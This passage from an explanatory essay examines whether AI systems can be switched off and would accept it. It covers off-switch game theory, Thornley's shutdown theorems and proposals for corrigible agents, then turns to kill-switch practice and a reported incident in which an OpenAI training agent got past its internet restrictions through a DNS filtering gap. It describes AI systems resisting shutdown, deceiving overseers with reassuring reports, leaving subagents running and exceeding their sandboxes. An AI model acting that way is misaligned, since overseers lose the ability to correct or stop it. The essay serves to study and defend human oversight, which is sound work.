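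A case under the GDPR gives some idea of what "meaningful" may require. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the credit agency claimed trade secrets, it had to show them to the authority or court, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation. The ruling deals fairly sensibly with all three of Burrell's sources of opacity, at least for a credit score.

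Article 86 is narrower than Lazar's duty. It helps someone who has already had a bad decision and knows enough to ask, but it doesn't by itself let the public judge whether the whole system is acceptable. Other parts of the Act help with this, for example by requiring public bodies to register their use of many high-risk systems in an EU database. Article 86 also doesn't by itself give anyone the power to change a decision, so the council of the imagined city could comply fully by sending every refused applicant a clear and truthful letter.

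## Why does the power to switch a system off matter, and would the system accept it?

A council that can explain every refusal its housing system makes may still want to be able to shut the system down. Some reasons for an off switch have nothing to do with results, such as the objection to living under a power that nobody can check. The more common reason is that the system might do serious harm and somebody should be able to prevent it. How useful the switch is for preventing harm depends on how often the system goes wrong, how bad the harm would be, and how well the person at the switch can detect the system's errors.

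### What a switch is worth

Suppose that each day the system either works properly and does an amount of good *G*, or develops a fault and does harm *L*. The chance of a fault is *p*. Every morning an officer decides whether to let the system run or shut it down until the next day. She stops a sound system with probability *e* and lets a faulty one run with the same probability.

Without the switch, a day is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. The switch prevents harm worth *p*(1 − *e*)*L* and gives up good worth (1 − *p*)*eG*. So where running the system unchecked is worthwhile on average, the switch adds value only if

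*e* < *pL* / (*pL* + (1 − *p*)*G*)

| Good done, *G* | Harm done, *L* | Chance of a fault, *p* | The switch helps if the officer errs less than | Daily effect of an officer who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5% | about 34% | +3.55 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1% | about 1% | −0.91 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.1% | about 33% | +3.50 |

When the system improves from one fault in 20 days to one in 1,000, the officer has to be right about 99% of the time to be of any use. If she is wrong 10% of the time, then over 1,000 days she stops the system on about 100 days when it is working properly, which loses 1,000 units of good. She also has a 90% chance of catching the one fault. That prevents 90 units of harm on average if a fault does 100 units, but 4,500 if it does 5,000, perhaps because it cancels thousands of tenancies at once.

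Better average performance therefore weakens this case for human intervention, unless rare failures do great harm. When the danger is rare and large, the officer can also choose to press the switch only at signs of a disaster. She might then stop the system on just 1% of sound days and miss half of the faults, but the switch would still add about 2.4 units a day in the last row of the table.

The council also has to estimate *p*, and a good record is weakest as evidence against rare disasters, which are what the switch is for. After 1,000 days without a fault, the council might reasonably guess that *p* is 0.1% or less. But if *p* were 0.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no faults in 1,000 days. With a harm of 5,000, a system that fails on 0.3% of days does more harm than good on average, so nobody should run it unchecked.

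### The off-switch game

All of this assumes that the system stops when the officer presses the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that can disable its own off switch would have reason to leave it working. Here, saying that a machine "wants" or "prefers" something means only that it reliably acts to bring it about, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it.

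The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind whose value to her is *U*. She knows *U*, while the robot has only a spread of probabilities over what *U* might be. The robot moves first and can:

- act at once, bypassing her, which yields *U*
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, so that she can either let it go ahead (*U*) or switch the robot off (0).

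A rational person allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if *U* is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of *U* and 0. If the robot bypasses her, it has to rely on its average estimate, written E[*U*], and can expect only the larger of E[*U*] and 0. Its gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This gain is never negative, because someone who knows *U* when she chooses can always do what the robot would have done without her. For example, if the robot assigns a 70% chance to the action being worth 10 and a 30% chance to it being worth −10, acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 7 on average, because she would block the action if it were worth −10, so the robot gains 3 by deferring.

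If the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, the gain falls to 0.5, and at 100% it falls to zero. The gain depends on doubt about whether *U* is positive or negative. A robot that puts *U* between 2 and 12 is still unsure of its value, but it gains nothing by asking, since the human would always say yes. It also has no reason to disable the switch, unless waiting would make the outcome even slightly worse.

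The human's choice also has to depend on *U*. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot has no incentive to allow a shutdown by lightning, because lightning is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a helpful machine may have a good reason to bypass people who make mistakes. In their example, a toddler should not have an off switch for the self-driving car taking him to nursery.

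If the human in the 70/30 example errs at rate *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e*, so the robot gains by waiting only if she errs less than 30% of the time. The council's formula gives the same limit when *p* is 30% and *G* and *L* are both 10. So a machine that shares people's aims will value the switch as they would if they cared only about average results, but it will use its own estimate of *p*. If it puts the chance of a fault at 0.1%, with *G* = 10 and *L* = 100, it has reason to defer only to someone who errs less than about 1% of the time, and few of the reviewers in the studies of human oversight were that reliable.

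A constant error rate is rather unfair to people, who usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this by supposing that the human lets the action go ahead with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

where a higher β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, she wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, but almost never blocks one worth 50. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

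σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is how steeply her chance of saying yes rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first part of the formula grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her sensitivity to what is at stake. The second part is what the robot would expect to lose if she intervened at random.

Designers shouldn't simply make machines very unsure of what people want, because a robot that has no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the robot more willing to wait but less valuable, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the robot still needs some uncertainty, because without any it will disable its switch if the human isn't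 fully rational.

The game also lasts only one round, and the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Today's systems learn about people from enormous amounts of text and conversation, so they might learn comparatively little from someone pressing the switch.

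### A machine that is sure and wrong

Suppose the housing system assigns a 99.9% probability to working properly and accounts for the officer's 10% error rate. If she presses the switch, Bayes's rule says the system should raise its probability of a fault from 0.1% to only about 0.9%, because a mistake by the officer is still much more likely. With *G* = 10 and *L* = 100, carrying on still has an expected value of about 9 units, so a system that could ignore her would have reason to do so.

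If the system had initially put the chance of a fault at 5%, the same press would have raised its estimate to about 32%, and stopping would have looked clearly better. So if faults really happen on 5% of days, an overconfident system would ignore the officer when people have most to gain from her judgement. A system that gave the true problem zero probability would attribute every press to human error, however many officers pressed.

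*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines wrong beliefs in machines that learn people's aims by watching them, a method called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A machine programmed to obey every shutdown instruction may still be able to avoid situations in which anyone could give one. If it has learned the wrong aim, trivial details can determine whether the shutdown button works. In one example, the machine receives the instruction and stops because avoiding the button carries a small penalty. In another, avoiding the button brings a small reward, so nobody gets to press it.

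### Why a capable system might avoid shutdown

The robot in the off-switch game at least has the right general aim. A machine with some other aim may have a simpler reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a machine could try to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct.

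Capability matters because a machine can avoid being turned off only if it can recognise that shutdown might happen and act to prevent it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. As far as anyone can tell, MuZero has no information that people can turn it off and no way to stop them. An AI agent that browses the web, writes code and sends messages may have both.

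In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this reasoning proves less than people suppose. Staying on may help a system achieve one of its goals, but it may have others, possibly including respect for people's wishes. If it cares about human welfare at all, it has a strong reason to stop when somebody warns it that carrying on would cause a catastrophe. Predicting whether a system would resist shutdown therefore requires knowing its goals and how it weighs them.

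Mathematicians have tried to get around not knowing a system's goals by counting the possible ones. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, avoiding shutdown helps achieve most possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a fact about most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular system will behave.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the count to training. They assumed that a system is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that would have made it behave well in training. In an unfamiliar situation, any goal that favours shutdown has a counterpart that swaps the value of shutting down with the value of some state the system could keep returning to. If the system gives enough weight to the future, the counterpart favours staying on. Because there are many such states, the goals that favour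 staying on heavily outnumber the rest. Thorstad finds it implausible that all these goals are equally likely. He says a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it never encountered one in training.

He is probably right that good behaviour carries over to new situations better than the assumption implies. Some leading AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, but Thorstad thinks the evidence is too limited to show that they would do so when a catastrophe was at stake.

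Thorstad disputes the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival. A city also needs its off switch to work in much less dramatic cases, such as when a system treats disabled applicants unfairly but houses everyone else well. The system's good intentions are less of a safeguard there, because it could sincerely judge, by its own measure, that the officer's decision to switch it off is a mistake.

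### Corrigibility and the indifferent machine

If a system's goals might lead it to resist, designers could try to build in a separate willingness to accept correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the word "corrigible" for a system that goes along with whatever its creators see as a correction, even though it would usually have reasons to resist. Thorstad lists their four conditions. A corrigible system:

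1. tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

Obedience would satisfy only the first condition. A housing system could stop as soon as an officer pressed the off button, but send her reports so reassuring that she never pressed it. It could also hand its work to a new program that had no off button.

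Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. In *New paper* (2014), its announcement of the corrigibility paper, MIRI conceded that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all the requirements.

One early proposal, utility indifference, aims to make a machine value being shut down and staying on equally. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A very capable system could defeat this safeguard by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But it would have no reason to do so if it did equally well, by its own measure, whether or not the guard pressed the detonator.

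Suppose a system's expected score is 100 if it keeps running and 5 if someone presses its shutdown button. The designer adds 95 points whenever someone presses the button, so the expected score is 100 either way. If the expected scores change, the designer adjusts the bonus to keep them equal. The system therefore gains nothing by preventing or provoking a press.

But an indifferent system also gains nothing by keeping the shutdown button working. If a cable breaks, it has no reason to repair it, and if the easiest upgrade would delete the shutdown code, it has no reason to choose a harder one that keeps it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets the goal of a system that also wants to preserve the switch, even when it can modify itself, and indifference alone doesn't provide this. Nor does it give the system a reason to make sure that any helper programs it creates can be shut down. *Human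 Control* (2023) distinguishes a system's decision to obey from whether the system and all its subagents have in fact shut down, and an indifferent system might well decide to obey while some of its subagents keep running.

The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to keep its switch working, because it learns something about the human's wishes when the human presses it. The robot loses that reason as it becomes confident in its own judgment, whereas the bonus of 95 doesn't depend on how confident the system is.

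### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. To find out exactly which features of a machine cause the difficulty, he proved three theorems that show how hard it is to meet all three conditions at once.

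The First Theorem connects an agent's preferences to how it treats the button. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will press it. The agent could cut this to 10%, raise it to 90%, or leave the button alone. It will reliably choose 10% if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and 90% if it prefers what would happen after a press. The theorem has six conditions, most of which seem sensible. For example, the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and if it prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers a better chance of getting the preferred one. A more debatable condition is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of its effects.

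The natural solution is an agent that has no preference about when it stops, but the Second Theorem shows that such agents are rare. Imagine an agent that discovers facts and always prefers more of them. It might have a short life or a long one, and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, which makes 36 pairs of a short life with a long one. If it has no preference between a short life with 4 facts and a long life with 3, it must prefer a long life with 4 facts to that short life, because it prefers 4 facts to 3 in a long life. It can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so in at least 30 it will prefer to stop early or to stop late.

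The Third Theorem shows that an agent may be willing to give something up to satisfy its preference about shutdown. Suppose the fact-finder prefers 4 facts today and 10 tomorrow to 6 today and 7 tomorrow, which takes only a little patience. Suppose it also prefers 6 today and 7 tomorrow to 6 today followed by shutdown. It must then prefer 4 today and 10 tomorrow to 6 today followed by shutdown, so it would give up two facts today to avoid being shut down tonight. A more patient agent will give up more.

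*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal control of AI agents, concludes that the qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to tell better options from worse ones, can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with its shutdown button.

Thorstad replies with the example of his dog. The dog wants to eat something he has found on the pavement, but he drops it when Thorstad asks him to. His preference changes with the request, and Thorstad thinks an AI system's could too. In Thornley's First Theorem, nobody has asked the agent to stop. A request to stop would give the agent evidence that something is wrong. After a request, an agent that cares about people's wishes will also see a difference between leaving the shutdown button alone and tampering with it, which breaks the condition that it doesn't care about tampering.

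Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that anyone could rely on it. Tampering is hard to define. He writes in a later paper that an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying the user. Engineers also can't yet inspect a trained system well enough to be confident that its dislike of tampering is strong enough and covers every case. So the theorems show that a designer who wants to be sure a system won't resist shutdown must find a condition that the system breaks, and make certain that it does break it. They don't show that capable systems will resist.

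### An agent with incomplete preferences

Thornley chose to break the completeness condition, which rules out a kind of gap that most people have in their preferences. For example, someone might sometimes choose pistachio ice cream over mint and sometimes mint over pistachio. She might always pick mint with chocolate chips over plain mint, yet still go back and forth between pistachio and mint with chips. Her preferences are incomplete, because improving one option doesn't settle the choice.

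In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes building much larger preference gaps into machines. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent compares lives of the same length in the ordinary way but has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good one of them is.

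Thornley argues that an agent that chose at random between a short life and a long one would not necessarily resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. It therefore chooses between different chances of short and long lives. For those choices he derives a rule he calls neutrality, under which the agent never gives up anything it values just to make one length more likely than another.

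He illustrates the rule with a badly misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down, and if it resisted, it would make one fewer paperclip.

| | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resists | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser compares the averages and resists shutdown. The POST agent compares its options within each column. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 if it stops early, and 3 rather than 2 if it stops late, so it allows shutdown. The proposal is attractive because it works even though the agent's goal has nothing to do with what people want.

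The argument assumes that resistance uses up some resource. Thornley thinks it almost always does, even if only time or energy. One exception he discusses is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button, simply because that was the best site. Several separate buttons would make such an accident much less dangerous. Another is an agent that treats successful resistance as a sign of its own power, and so expects to make 10 paperclips afterwards rather than 2. Neither option is then better in both columns, and neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice, partly because an agent that resisted would put very little effort into resisting.

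In small experiments, researchers trained agents to collect coins on a grid and gave them less reward for repeatedly choosing games of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each game. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. Even when a POST agent could collect many more coins by extending a game, it chose between the short and long games at random. Thornley had already argued that POST agents can invest for the long term, for example by giving up $1 for the user now to earn $3 later, but that doesn't help when the gain comes from running for longer. A neutral housing system would presumably not spend anything on protecting itself from a power cut, so the city's engineers would have to protect it.

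A more serious limit for people who want a say over AI decision-makers is that Thornley's proposal covers shutdown but not the rest of corrigibility. The paperclip agent would let people turn it off, but it would still have reason to resist a change of goal, because with a new goal it would make fewer paperclips however long it ran. Residents who wanted to keep the housing system but change its ranking rules would need more than this proposal offers.

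*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends giving a machine the final goal of shutting down. If it escaped people's control, it would turn itself off rather than harm anyone. Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that such a machine would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by threatening them. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is less serious than it looks. Even so, a housing system with that goal would need a constant reason to keep working.

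### Making human power the aim

Another approach gives machines the aim of keeping people powerful. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They measure a person's power roughly by how well she could achieve a wide range of possible goals, allowing for the mistakes people make. They then combine everyone's power in a way that favours those who have least. The AI system pursues this combined measure "softly", leaning towards better options without pushing any to the extreme.

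A system that preserves people's power can make different choices from one that is helpful in the ordinary sense. For example, a family probably wants to stay near its present school (90%), but it might want to move near grandparents (5%) or have more space (5%). One plan guarantees the school and rules out the other two options. Another gives the family an 80% chance of getting whichever of the three it turns out to want. A system that acts on its best guess takes the first plan, because it satisfies the family 90% of the time. A system that preserves the family's power would probably take the second, because it keeps all three options open.

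People might want to stop the system, so a machine with this aim would have a reason to keep its off switch working. It would still have that reason if it became certain of what people want today, whereas the robot in the off-switch game would lose its reason. The proposal is also directly relevant to gradual disempowerment, because the machine would count it as a loss if people became less able to shape their society. Oberman says this kind of measure is the closest to the one in his model of AI advice.

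However, the off switch would be only one part of people's power. If the machine's services gave people many more options than the switch did, the measure could favour keeping the machine running against their wishes. Somebody would also have to decide which goals count and how to weigh one person's power against another's. The residents of the imagined city disagree about such questions, so a machine that settled them permanently would take away part of the say it was supposed to protect.

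### Anthropic's case for accepting oversight

Designers can also ask a system to accept human oversight even when it judges that it shouldn't. Anthropic does this in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, which describes the character and priorities the company wants them to have. During the current period of AI development, it asks the models to prioritise not undermining legitimate human oversight over their broader ethical judgement. A model may object, and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or escape to avoid correction or shutdown.

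Anthropic's main reason for keeping the power to switch a model off is that its training methods are imperfect. A model could end up with mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it, so people need to be able to notice and correct this. Anthropic also argues that people can't yet verify an AI system's motives and reasoning. Even if a model is right that it should resist, and has good grounds for confidence, its overseers don't have the same evidence. Anthropic wants them to be able to trust the model anyway.

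This reasoning is easier to see with many models than with one. Suppose 100 models each conclude that they should resist shutdown, and 90 of them are right. Each model that is right does 10 units of good by resisting, and each that is wrong does 100 units of harm. Together they do 900 units of good and 1,000 of harm, so people would be better off if none of them resisted. A model's confidence doesn't show that it is one of the 90, because the other 10 are just as confident.

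The constitution accepts that a model that never resists won't resist even when resisting would be right. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often models are right and how much good or harm their resistance would do. If 99 of the 100 models were right, resistance would do 990 units of good and 100 of harm, and the rule against it would seem to do more harm than good. That is one reason to tie the priority to a period in which nobody can check these numbers. Someone will have to decide when that period is over, and a model's own assurance would be poor grounds for the decision.

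A written priority also works only as well as the training that instils it. Thornley points out that developers may reward the wrong behaviour, that a system may learn the wrong lesson even from the right rewards, and that nobody can yet check which lesson it learned. He therefore offers POST as a third line of defence, behind alignment and training the system to be reluctant to resist shutdown.

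All these proposals try to make the system accept the switch. Pettit's slave was unfree because his safety depended on his master's character, and people depend on the system's character in a similar way if the switch works only while the system cooperates. They are better off than the slave if they can inspect the system's disposition and retrain it, but for now they can inspect it only poorly. A switch that cut the power whatever the system preferred would be a firmer check, provided people could bear to use it.

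## Could a society that depends on AI still switch it off?

Even if the imagined city's housing system stops whenever an officer tells it to, the council may be unable to leave it off. If a serious fault forces a shutdown on Friday, families in temporary rooms will still need flats on Monday. With the old housing officers gone, the council will soon want to turn the system back on, even if the fault hasn't been fixed.

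*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the conditions a simple off switch depends on: people must recognise the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and stop those parts without creating a worse hazard. These conditions are often met for a single model on known machines, but they are harder to meet when an AI system runs in many places at once or when essential services rely on it.

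### What a switch can stop

| What people stop | Who can do it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | the organisation running it | instructions it has already sent, and other agents |
| One customer's access to a model | the customer or the provider | the same work, using another provider's model |
| A model at its developer | the developer | copies that other people run, and rival models |
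| A data centre | its operator | the same model in other data centres |
| All copies of a model | nobody alone | copies on machines that nobody has found |

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, told USA Today that shutting down a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy", because someone can cut its power or block its internet access. But cutting off a building stops everything in it, and may not stop the model that caused the alarm. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and The Indian Express (2026) adds that these sites have backup systems to preserve their work in an outage. A model's developer is better placed to stop it, because the developer can withdraw the model from every data centre it uses. US bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep that ability.

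Stopping a system also does not undo its earlier actions. An opinion piece in Gulf News gives the example of an AI agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. If the company then stops the agent, the payment may still go through, and staff have to find out whether they can cancel it. Before the city could safely restart its housing system, it would have to trace every letter the system had sent and every offer it had withdrawn.

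The most extreme measures are meant to reach every copy of an AI system at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI systems built to fight the rogue one. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". They would hardly be needed against a system that doesn't resist, but they give an idea of the harm involved in making certain that every copy stops. Without the internet, for example, the world would also lose much of its banking, logistics and medicine.

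### Britain's advice on pulling the plug

In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on computer security, published interim advice on running AI agents. It followed several incidents in which agents did things nobody had asked for. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* mentions a government-backed assessment in July that found 19 cases across 10 evaluation runs in which agents took actions involving real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried and failed to attack an open-source software project.

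The NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on its agents immediately. Ending an agent's process may not be enough. Turner writes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the organisation may also need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. An agent works by repeatedly sending text to a model and acting on the reply, so if staff cut that connection, even a forgotten copy of the agent will have no new replies to act on. Cutting network access stops it from sending anything more to other systems.

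Other parts of the advice make the switch easier to use. Each agent should have its own identity, so staff can revoke one agent's permissions without locking out the rest. Its traffic should be easy to attribute, so an outsider who notices something odd knows whom to call. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are around to watch.

In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the company ProCircular recommends giving agents credentials that expire, so that they don't run forever. An agent would then lose its access unless somebody renewed its credentials, even if nobody pressed an off switch. But busy staff seem quite likely to set the credentials to renew automatically, which would remove this protection.

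Few organisations appear ready to follow the NCSC's advice. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells data-security products, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. Some of these organisations could presumably stop an agent but have never tried.

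### Substitutes and open copies

Switching off one model may not stop the work it was doing. Programmers call the software around a model a harness, which the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) defines as the tools, workflows and controls that surround the model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the model is like an actor and the harness like the stage and script. If one actor drops out, an understudy can step in. Likewise, a harness that loses its connection to OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, then to another American provider, then to a Chinese model.

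Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch worked. That may be true if the switch must stop every possible agent, but it makes the ordinary case sound more hopeless than it is. A harness may, as he says, be only 20 to 30 lines of code, but it can do very little without a capable model, which needs expensive hardware. If the large providers all cut an agent off, it would have to rely on whatever model it could find elsewhere.

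The AI available elsewhere is improving, however. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable machines can then run a copy, and the developer can't recall it. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the capabilities that led it to strengthen its safeguards. An off switch held by the leading developers would then work on the most capable systems only until open models caught up.

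How much it matters that other models and copies are available depends on why people want to stop a system. If the model a council uses to allocate flats has a fault, the council needs a substitute, and it helps that one is easy to find. If residents decide that no AI system should allocate flats, the council can stop using them, whatever copies exist elsewhere. But if the danger is that people could misuse any capable model, switching off one system is not enough, because they could use another copy.

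Countries that rely on foreign models have less control over whether those models are switched off, because people abroad can make that decision too. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, warns that if the state can't control the technologies the country depends on, neither can the people it represents. Britain could block a foreign company's model at home, but it would find it much harder to make the company keep the model running.

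### When going back costs more than the fault

Suppose that taking housing allocation back from the AI system would cost the city 5 in the first year, while the officers still work there and remember the old procedure. Each later year adds 20, as officers leave and other departments connect their own software to the system. In year *n*, going back costs

5 + 20 × (*n* − 1)

Now suppose the system develops a fault that nobody can repair, and leaving the system on will cost the city 30. In year two, going back costs 25, so the council should do it. In year three, going back costs 45, so a sensible council will put up with the fault. By year ten, the council would put up with any fault that cost less than 185.

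The council has the same right to switch the system off in year ten as in year one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations in this position, which keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it but have no workable alternative. Their test is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", rather than whether people have a nominal right to withdraw it. In year ten the council could in practice switch the system off only if its faults were disastrous. In the passage Joy quoted, Kaczynski warned of the extreme case, in which turning the machines off would amount to suicide and so no fault would be bad enough to justify going back.

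Real costs probably wouldn't rise so evenly. They might jump when the last experienced officer left and then level off, because a city can build a new housing office from scratch at some fixed price. Costs for a whole society might take longer to level off, because if the housing office, the hospitals and the benefits office all use AI, each one's emergency plan may assume that the others are still working.

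Many faults also don't require people to take over the task permanently. The council could switch off the housing system for two days for repairs, and families would wait two days longer. An ambulance service that used AI to send out crews couldn't pause for even two minutes. Dependence therefore makes a system hardest to switch off when its work can't wait or the fault can't be repaired.

In the example, the city pays for both the fault and going back, but in practice different people may pay for each. Vermeer points out that a company that shuts down a data centre also stops its other customers' work there, and may lose money and goodwill as a result. He thinks the company is very unlikely to use its kill switch if it isn't liable for the harm caused by leaving the system on. Suppose shutting down would cost the company 10 and spare outsiders harm worth 30. Society would gain 20 overall,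 but the company would lose 10.

### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The update reactivated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders without recording that they had already been filled. Knight sent more than four million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made it worse.

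Everyone at Knight wanted to stop the trading, and the software did not prevent them from doing so. They failed because they didn't know which part was causing the trouble and had no clear procedure for disconnecting first and investigating afterwards. American rules already required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking those rules. European rules in force since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading.

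Even that wouldn't reverse trades a firm has already made, and much of Knight's loss came from shares it had bought and then had to sell. Trading also suits a kill switch unusually well, because the firm loses its own money, can see the loss within minutes, and can be disconnected while other firms carry on trading. The Knight case is therefore good evidence that a switch needs a rehearsed procedure, but it shows little about whether people would shut down something they can't do without.

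The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows what can happen when organizations suddenly lose computers they depend on. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

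Many British doctors' surgeries lost access to their patient records that day. The health service fell back on paper records and handwritten prescriptions, which were slow but kept the surgeries open. This worked because staff still knew how to work on paper and the outage was short.

The CrowdStrike outage was unplanned and wasn't a failure of AI. A shutdown with a week's notice would have done much less damage. But switching off an AI system could be harder to recover from. Most organisations hit by the outage got the same software back within days, and a city that switches off an AI system it no longer trusts can't count on having it back that soon.

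### GPT-4o and OpenAI's September pause

People may also object to losing a system they could easily replace. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others were attached to its warmer manner and said they felt they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman said paying customers would get the model back.

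GPT-4o's users could switch immediately to a newer and generally more capable model, so the protests weren't mainly about losing a service. They fit the finding of Sharma and colleagues that people rate some conversations highly even when the chatbot may be distorting their judgement. But OpenAI had withdrawn the model to simplify its product and could easily restore it. It might well have refused to do so if it had found a dangerous fault. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, with about two weeks' notice, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again but the company went ahead, which suggests that a model is easier to withdraw once most people have stopped using it.

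In September 2026 OpenAI had to stop one of its own systems for safety reasons. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives the company's account. On 20 September, an agent in a training run sent questions to an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no access to the live internet. It had found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

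According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Whatever level this alert had, a delay of two and a half hours is long for a company with full control of its own machines. Much of the delay seems to have come from confusion among staff, as it did at Knight. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automatic limits can act on a warning before anyone understands the problem, but they also have to work when staff need them.

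The company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more security testing. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. This is evidence that a developer can voluntarily interrupt expensive work, even with rivals close behind.

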